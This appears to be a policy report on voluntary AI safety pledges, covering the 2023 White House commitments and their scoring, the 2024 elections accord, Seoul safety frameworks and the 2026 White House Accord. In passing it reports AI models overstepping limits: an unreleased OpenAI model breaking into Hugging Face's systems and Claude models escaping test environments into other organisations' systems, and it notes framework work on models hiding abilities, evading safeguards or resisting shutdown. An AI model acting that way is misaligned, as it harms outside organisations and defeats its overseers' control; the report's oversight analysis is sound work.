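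Some programmes do seem to have worked. The EPA's 33/50 programme aimed to cut certain toxic releases by 33% and then 50%. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (Prakash, McGuire and Hoang, 2017) found that it led plants to adopt more measures against pollution, and that some of these lasted after the programme ended. Resources (2007) argues that a programme with little effect on each participant can do more good overall if it attracts many of them. It advises governments to agree on a realistic baseline first, which the car pledges never had.

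*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that programme design matters. It combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that participants improved more, both environmentally and financially, in programmes with better governance, meaning more rigorous internal rules and procedures. Most earlier studies covered only one programme each, so they could not make this comparison.

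However, strict programmes may also attract different firms. Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?*, point out that strictness affects a programme's legitimacy and effectiveness but also makes it more costly to join. If only well-run companies accept that cost, a strict programme will have good results partly because of which firms joined.

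Researchers agree more about the role of outside pressure. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that clear, impartial evaluation also appears to be necessary. Coglianese and Nash likewise find in *Motivating without Mandates* that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and regulatory threats, and that even where studies detect an effect, it is usually small. In a wider review, *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) similarly conclude that mandatory rules typically have a strong effect on firms' environmental performance, while voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to improve it significantly.

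All this research concerns pollution, where cutting emissions seldom gives a company anything to sell. Automatic braking helps the person who buys the car, and carmakers could advertise it, so companies may comply more readily with a safety pledge. Still, the braking pledge probably did little more than lead perhaps half a dozen companies to finish a year or more sooner, about as large an effect as Coglianese and Nash would expect.

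## The 2023 White House AI commitments and how companies scored on them

The AI commitments of 2023 are eight promises that leading developers made to the Biden White House about testing, securing and labelling AI systems. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Outsiders could judge each carmaker's record on the braking pledge by the share of its vehicles that had the equipment, but the AI commitments contain no comparable number.

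The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them to find dangerous behaviour;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and insiders;
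4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin;
6. publish reports on new models' capabilities, limits and safety tests;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

### What the wording required

The July 2023 commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to produce a safety report on it. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant the day of release, these commitments would apply only when a company released a model more powerful than any already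 available.

For the second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which brought in companies well behind the leaders. The new text also added qualifications, such as requiring companies to consider each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The public fact sheets left out the limits on scope and said simply that companies would test their AI systems before release. NHTSA and IIHS had similarly announced the braking pledge without its 95% definition.

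Some clauses are fairly firm. Only people whose job requires it may access model weights, and companies must publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Others are much looser. For example, the companies "commit generally" to protecting children. The promise to mark AI-generated content covers only systems introduced after the company has developed a way to mark such content, and the text sets no deadline for that.

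The 2023 White House commitments set no deadlines. The companies agreed to publish reports about their models, but not about how fully they had kept the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking.

### How Wang and colleagues turned the promises into scores

Because the commitments did not define a passing standard, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator required 480 decisions.

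A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. Otherwise, it scored zero. Wang and colleagues used evidence they gathered by 31 December 2024 and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They read company blogs, technical reports and policies, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for documents they had missed. For indicators about a specific model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

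Two authors scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), which they call substantial agreement. But the companies passed only about half the indicators, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so a good deal of the scoring depended on judgement. The whole team settled the other 117 items by discussion and named the commitments' vague wording as a main source of disagreement.

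The fourth commitment shows how a promise became a score. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". (A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw.) Wang and colleagues made two indicators out of this:

- The company has set up a bounty, contest or prize that covers its flagship AI system, and has published enough about it for outsiders to take part.
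- The company has extended an existing bug bounty programme to AI.

Google had expanded its existing rewards programme to cover attacks specific to generative AI. That earned the second point but not the first, so Google scored 50% on this commitment.

Google had done everything the commitment's wording required, because "or" lets a company choose either route. Adobe, Amazon and Meta lost a point for the same reason, and Inflection lost one because it had no older programme to extend. If either route had counted as full compliance, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

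The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged the same bounty programmes differently in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing. He said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, partly for covering such problems. He also found that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Yet he thought even a bounty with such gaps arguably complied, because the promise was so vague.

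### The results

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points in the latest table of scores, an average of 53.3%. Different copies of the abstract give 52%, 53% or 54%.

| Signed | Score of each company (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
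| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The top six companies all belonged to the Frontier ModelForum, an industry body for AI safety. The first two groups both had more than 15 months to act and publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better. If so, the gap between the groups is weak evidence of what signing achieved.

The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

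| Commitment | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92 |
| Public reporting | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 55 |
| Information sharing | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 35 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34 |
| Model weight security | 23, or 17 without Palantir's default points |

The 92% average for marking content is inflated because eight of the companies had no flagship model that made audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, including a zero for Apple. Excluding all points given for promises that did not apply to a company would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

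A default score also explains why Wang and colleagues give two averages for model weight security. The average in their abstract is 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The average in their table is 23%, with ten at zero, because Palantir receives full marks on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. The lower figure better reflects what companies disclosed about their security. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

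Palantir's case is one reason Wang and colleagues want commitments to fit each company's role. They point to a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because the two companies run different platforms.

On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering every danger on the White House's list, including a model's ability to copy itself. Meta told Transformer that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess its models' autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies credited with sharing information with government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to new models before and after release.

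No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Wang and colleagues denied OpenAI the point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact, though a more lenient scorer could have awarded it.

### What a score can and cannot show

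A company could keep a promise in full and still score zero for it, because the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of what they did, apart from the public reports on models. A score of 53% therefore does not necessarily mean that a company broke 47% of its promises.

The eight zeros for rewarding outside reports are stronger evidence of inaction than the 11 zeros for weight security. A developer has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, because the description could help a thief. It has much less reason to hide a bug bounty, since outsiders are unlikely to respond to a reward they have not heard of. Still, Cohere scored zero for rewarding outside reports even though it had an invitation-only bounty, because it had published too little about the program.

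The search could also miss evidence. Wang and colleagues recorded "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at Amazon, but in explaining another of Amazon's scores, they noted that the company had reported using external red teams without publishing the results.

Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI received credit for external red-teaming because they took part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Meta received credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, although Wang and colleagues point out that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

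The scores also do not measure how well a company did the work. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based largely on its documents about o1. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reported that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower from the company said. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC told Transformer that outsiders do not know exactly what companies test for in red-teaming, or what the results are.

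These figures also cannot show whether the commitments led companies to do more than they would have done anyway. Nobody scored the companies on the same indicators before July 2023, and every developer has commercial reasons to do some of what it promised. For instance, all 16 met the indicator for reporting their models' capabilities, which is much the same as advertising them.

### What the companies said in reply

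Wang and colleagues do not mention giving companies a chance to contest their scores. But eight of the companies had already published accounts of their own conduct, and some claimed more credit than the study gave them. Meta counted publicly releasing information about its models as keeping its promise to share information, while Wang and colleagues counted only sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

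Anthropic's account was more useful because it listed each commitment beside what the company had done about it. Wang and colleagues recommend the format to other developers, though they note that the format does not prove Anthropic met their standard.

In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found some progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on information sharing and rewards for outside reports, which broadly agrees with the later scores. Wang and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025 and published it in conference proceedings that October, but kept the December 2024 cut-off. Their scores therefore describe conduct that was nearly two years old by December 2026.

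### A second case: the 2024 elections accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies announced an accord containing eight further promises to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The promises included flagging deepfakes and removing deceptive content when needed. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 names, including OpenAI, TikTok, X and the chip designer Arm. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, objected that year that the promises were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress.

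On 18 December 2024, the institute began emailing signatories to ask what specific actions they had taken, preferably listed under each numbered commitment. It asked companies that had also signed the White House commitments to report on both. Signatories had about four weeks to answer.

In its reply, Google addressed the White House commitments one by one. On model weights, it wrote that it kept its models within its own infrastructure, "where we can apply" its security framework, but it did not mention the insider threat programme that the commitment calls for. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025), sent 12 days after the deadline, described its approach to responsible AI in general terms and did not follow the numbered list. It did state that Amazon had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs replied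 on the day of the request by pointing to an update it had already published.

Arm replied with a single paragraph about its work on the origin of digital content. An Arm employee had first asked which day the institute meant, because the institute's email gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th" and January 16th was a Thursday.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reported that many of the 27 signatories had given no account of their progress despite three opportunities: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, the AI Elections Accord's shared *Progress Update* page covering the months to September, and later the Brennan Center's own request. A company that did not respond to any of these is harder to excuse than one whose documents a researcher failed to find.

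In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center assumed good faith and did not check companies' statements against outside information. It considered only their responses and the pages they linked to, and judged firmly worded promises more strictly than loose ones. A company could still do badly by leaving things out. The Brennan Center (2025) noted that Adobe had described no policy directly addressing elections or misinformation. Adobe regarded current detection technology as ineffective and concentrated on recording where content came from.

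Wang and colleagues may mark down a company that does good work without publicizing it, while the Brennan Center may give too much credit to one that describes its work well. Neither could inspect companies' internal practices. With automakers, Consumer Reports could at least compare the companies' own production figures, which IIHS published, with the cars on sale.

The accord covered only the 2024 elections, and a review published in Just Security after they ended criticised its lack of concrete benchmarks. It has still remained a point of reference. Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote to Adobe in March that such voluntary efforts were imperfect, but "some of the only meaningful interventions" before that year's midterm elections. Three months later, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to publish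 regular transparency reports.

### The 2023 commitments after the change of administration

The Biden administration presented the commitments as temporary. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called them a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. It had also promised in July 2023 to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities.

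The Biden administration left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded its executive order on AI. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody undid the companies' commitments. Eight days after the inauguration, Amazon told the Brennan Center that it continued to invest in AI safety "in line with those commitments". But the White House pages that announced the commitments are now archived and labeled as historical material. The Trump administration later obtained its own promises in the White House Accord of September 2026.

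The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they are similar enough, so a company could argue that a state or European law has already released it from a promise.

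## The 2024 Seoul commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the 2023 White House commitments, these set a deadline. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone could check whether a company had published one. The companies also promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That promise is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

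### What the companies promised in Seoul

The commitments first appeared in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), since Britain and South Korea ran the summit together. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, repeats the eight White House promises in shortened form and adds new ones about severe risks. Each company promised to:

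1. assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it chose them;
3. describe how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds;
4. explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all;
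5. tell the public how it is carrying this out, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

The Seoul commitments state that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they don't specify who should be able to do so. They call for input on the thresholds from governments and other "trusted actors", but don't give them a veto. Carmakers had less freedom under the braking pledge, because the minimum standard came from an existing IIHS test that no single company could change.

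The Seoul commitments also say that the approaches in all the numbered paragraphs, including the one that contains the promise not to deploy, "may evolve in the future", provided that a company publicly explains why. On a literal reading, a company could drop that promise and still keep the commitments.

### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists companies' safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies joined the original 16 in making the Seoul commitments.

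| Record | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by August 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI | |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

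IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

Ten of the original 16 had therefore published something by March 2025, but fewer had published everything they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog, graded the signatories nine days after the deadline of 10 February and found that ten had left at least one component of the commitment unfulfilled. These included Meta and xAI, whose published documents had gaps, and Mistral, which had published nothing. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

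The deadline probably made a difference. METR compared three companies' frameworks in August 2024, and by March 2025 it had twelve to compare (METR, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so any effect was on the companies that followed. Similarly, the deadline in the braking pledge mattered most to the slowest firms.

The Seoul pledge had little effect on a few companies. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework at the 3 June 2026 evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), nearly 16 months after the deadline. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, also found no frameworks from Alibaba or DeepSeek, but neither company signed the pledge.

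### What the frameworks commit companies to

Most frameworks use "if-then" rules. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must add stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. Its early policies defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank until the company knew more about the models that would need them.

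*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how firm these rules are. The team, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low marks to wording such as "may consider" and higher marks to "will", and published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

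Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because they measure companies against practices that aviation has had decades to develop. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have scored far higher without developing new provisions.

Companies were better at describing how they would make decisions than at stating how much risk they would accept. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on having a procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model. None reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and thresholds often depended on unmeasurable terms like "severe". An outsider could learn from such a framework which committee would decide, but not what result would lead it to block a model's development or release.

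These scores measure only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through can outrank one that does more and writes less. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third, but its involvement is still a reason to treat that ranking with caution.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

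OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, for the first time since December 2023. It stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk and kept only the "high" and "critical" levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also began studying whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or resist being shut down. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as setting stronger requirements for reducing severe risks.

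In the most disputed change, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Experts were divided, and some praised the company for publishing the update at all.

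Clauses like this can lower standards across an industry without any company breaking a promise. Suppose three companies require safeguards that block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. If the third company releases its model first, and the others' frameworks let them lower their safeguards to match a rival's, all three can end up at 80%. European carmakers' carbon dioxide pledge had a similar condition, since it depended on foreign rivals making equivalent efforts.

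Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped the first version's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant revision to date.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

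- Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

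Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include public safety goals that it calls nonbinding and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of that report with few or no redactions, but Anthropic said none of its models required this yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

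Anthropic said it had rejected the option of keeping the pause on paper while defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass. Explaining the change openly was better, and the Seoul text requires it. But Anthropic still retreated from the promise that would have cost it most. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The case that it broke its own earlier policy is stronger than the case that it broke the Seoul commitments, which give companies a lot of room to change their policies.

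Google DeepMind's revisions also strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and models used only inside the company. But the institute urges it to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments", and says it is unclear who could halt a release without executives' agreement. The institute's reviewers found that Meta had also weakened its pause pledge, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

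### Disputes over particular releases

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities and safety tests. Stelling and colleagues say xAI failed to follow through, because it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also point out that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after the model, contained no such thresholds. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but without them Grok 4 could no longer fail the framework on those grounds.

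Self-reporting can hide problems like these. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) relied on xAI's answer to a survey when it recorded that the company had published and substantially implemented its framework.

OpenAI drew criticism in April 2025 for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. The Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, so whether OpenAI broke them depends on whether GPT-4.1 met that definition. A company can argue that a given release does not.

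The best-documented dispute is over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. This dispute mattered more than earlier ones because a California law now required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

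OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement.

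Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for working autonomously. OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it clarified the wording in a report released with the model, so nobody outside could have held it to that meaning beforehand. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

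### What OpenAI did when a model reached its top threshold

Most of the critics' evidence comes from thresholds that companies removed or reinterpreted, but companies have also acted on thresholds in some cases. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. The company says its policy led it to develop them.

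OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

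A second event makes the threshold's effect hard to isolate. During testing that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. The two-week pause followed the break-in, so OpenAI might well have slowed down even without a framework.

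OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch the attempts that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

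OpenAI clearly did something costly and told the public about it. Its framework also allowed the release, because the company judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. But OpenAI had also written the threshold, tested the model and designed the safeguards itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

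Even who was doing the assessing is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Outsiders have since gained some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments began too late to check the decision on Astra.

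### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest regular attempt to compare companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The table lists the results beside SaferAI's scores for the frameworks alone.

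| Company | SaferAI score for framework (2025) | Index grade for frameworks (July 2026) | Overall index grade (July 2026) | Overall index grade (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba | no framework | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | D |
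| DeepSeek | no framework | F | F | D |
| Mistral | no framework | F | F | not graded |

SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy before the company removed the pause, and the index's reviewers graded it afterwards. The reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change, but the company kept its overall C+, partly because it led on transparency and governance.

Both methods put Anthropic and OpenAI on top and xAI well behind, so that part of the ranking is fairly credible. Small differences mean less. OpenAI, for example, lost its C+ because its average was 2.28 and the cutoff is 2.3. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for not publishing frameworks, while DeepSeek got an F for the same omission. The institute explains that Chinese companies' grades largely reflect their country's regulation, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already cautioned that its norms suit Chinese firms less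 well.

The panel is also far from neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panelists are prominent researchers and advocates who worry about advanced AI. One of the seven founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier. The institute publishes only averages, so readers can't see whether one harsh reviewer lowered a grade.

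Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and they took four of the bottom five places. By not answering, they may have lost marks for things they do but don't publish, though a company with a good record has good reason to reply. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That argument is about how to make AI safe and doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

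## The White House Accord of September 2026 and the laws behind AI pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their own models, check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of directors oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, like the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Its first deadlines are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, so it has no compliance record yet. Laws in California and the European Union already require some of what AI companies promise, and a New York law will do so from January 2027.

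### What the six companies signed

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In December the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

The Accord's name is easy to misread. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), but the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. An executive order signed the same day directs federal agencies to use the term this way. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term covers whatever federal law defines as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that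 people set. A program that recommends films would qualify. The Accord's promises, however, apply only to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

The text fits on one page. It starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Each company then promises four layers of control:

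1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. It will give an internal team the power to check that these controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
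4. It will have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents at half of the signatories prompted the promise about hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

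The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They did not say when, or what would have to happen first.

### The deadlines set in December

The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December they agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five items:

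| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review its compliance | End of January 2027 |

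The last item, on the board committee, is weaker than the rest. The White House wrote that the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. A company whose committee first meets in March could still say it kept the pledge, because it only had to aim for January.

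Each company must also hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may begin without a finished standard to test against. The board's review is due on the same day as the standards, so at its first meeting the committee can learn little more than whether the standards exist.

The companies also have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that they have none for completing an audit or putting the safeguards fully into practice. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if it didn't receive its first report until 2028. Faisal also notes that the White House has not defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. The September text gives examples, such as biosecurity, but doesn't require any particular test.

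The roadmap is the only one of the five items that companies have agreed to announce. They could form their teams and hire their auditors without telling the public, though a company that has hired an auditor has strong reason to name it.

### Who chooses the auditor and who sees the results

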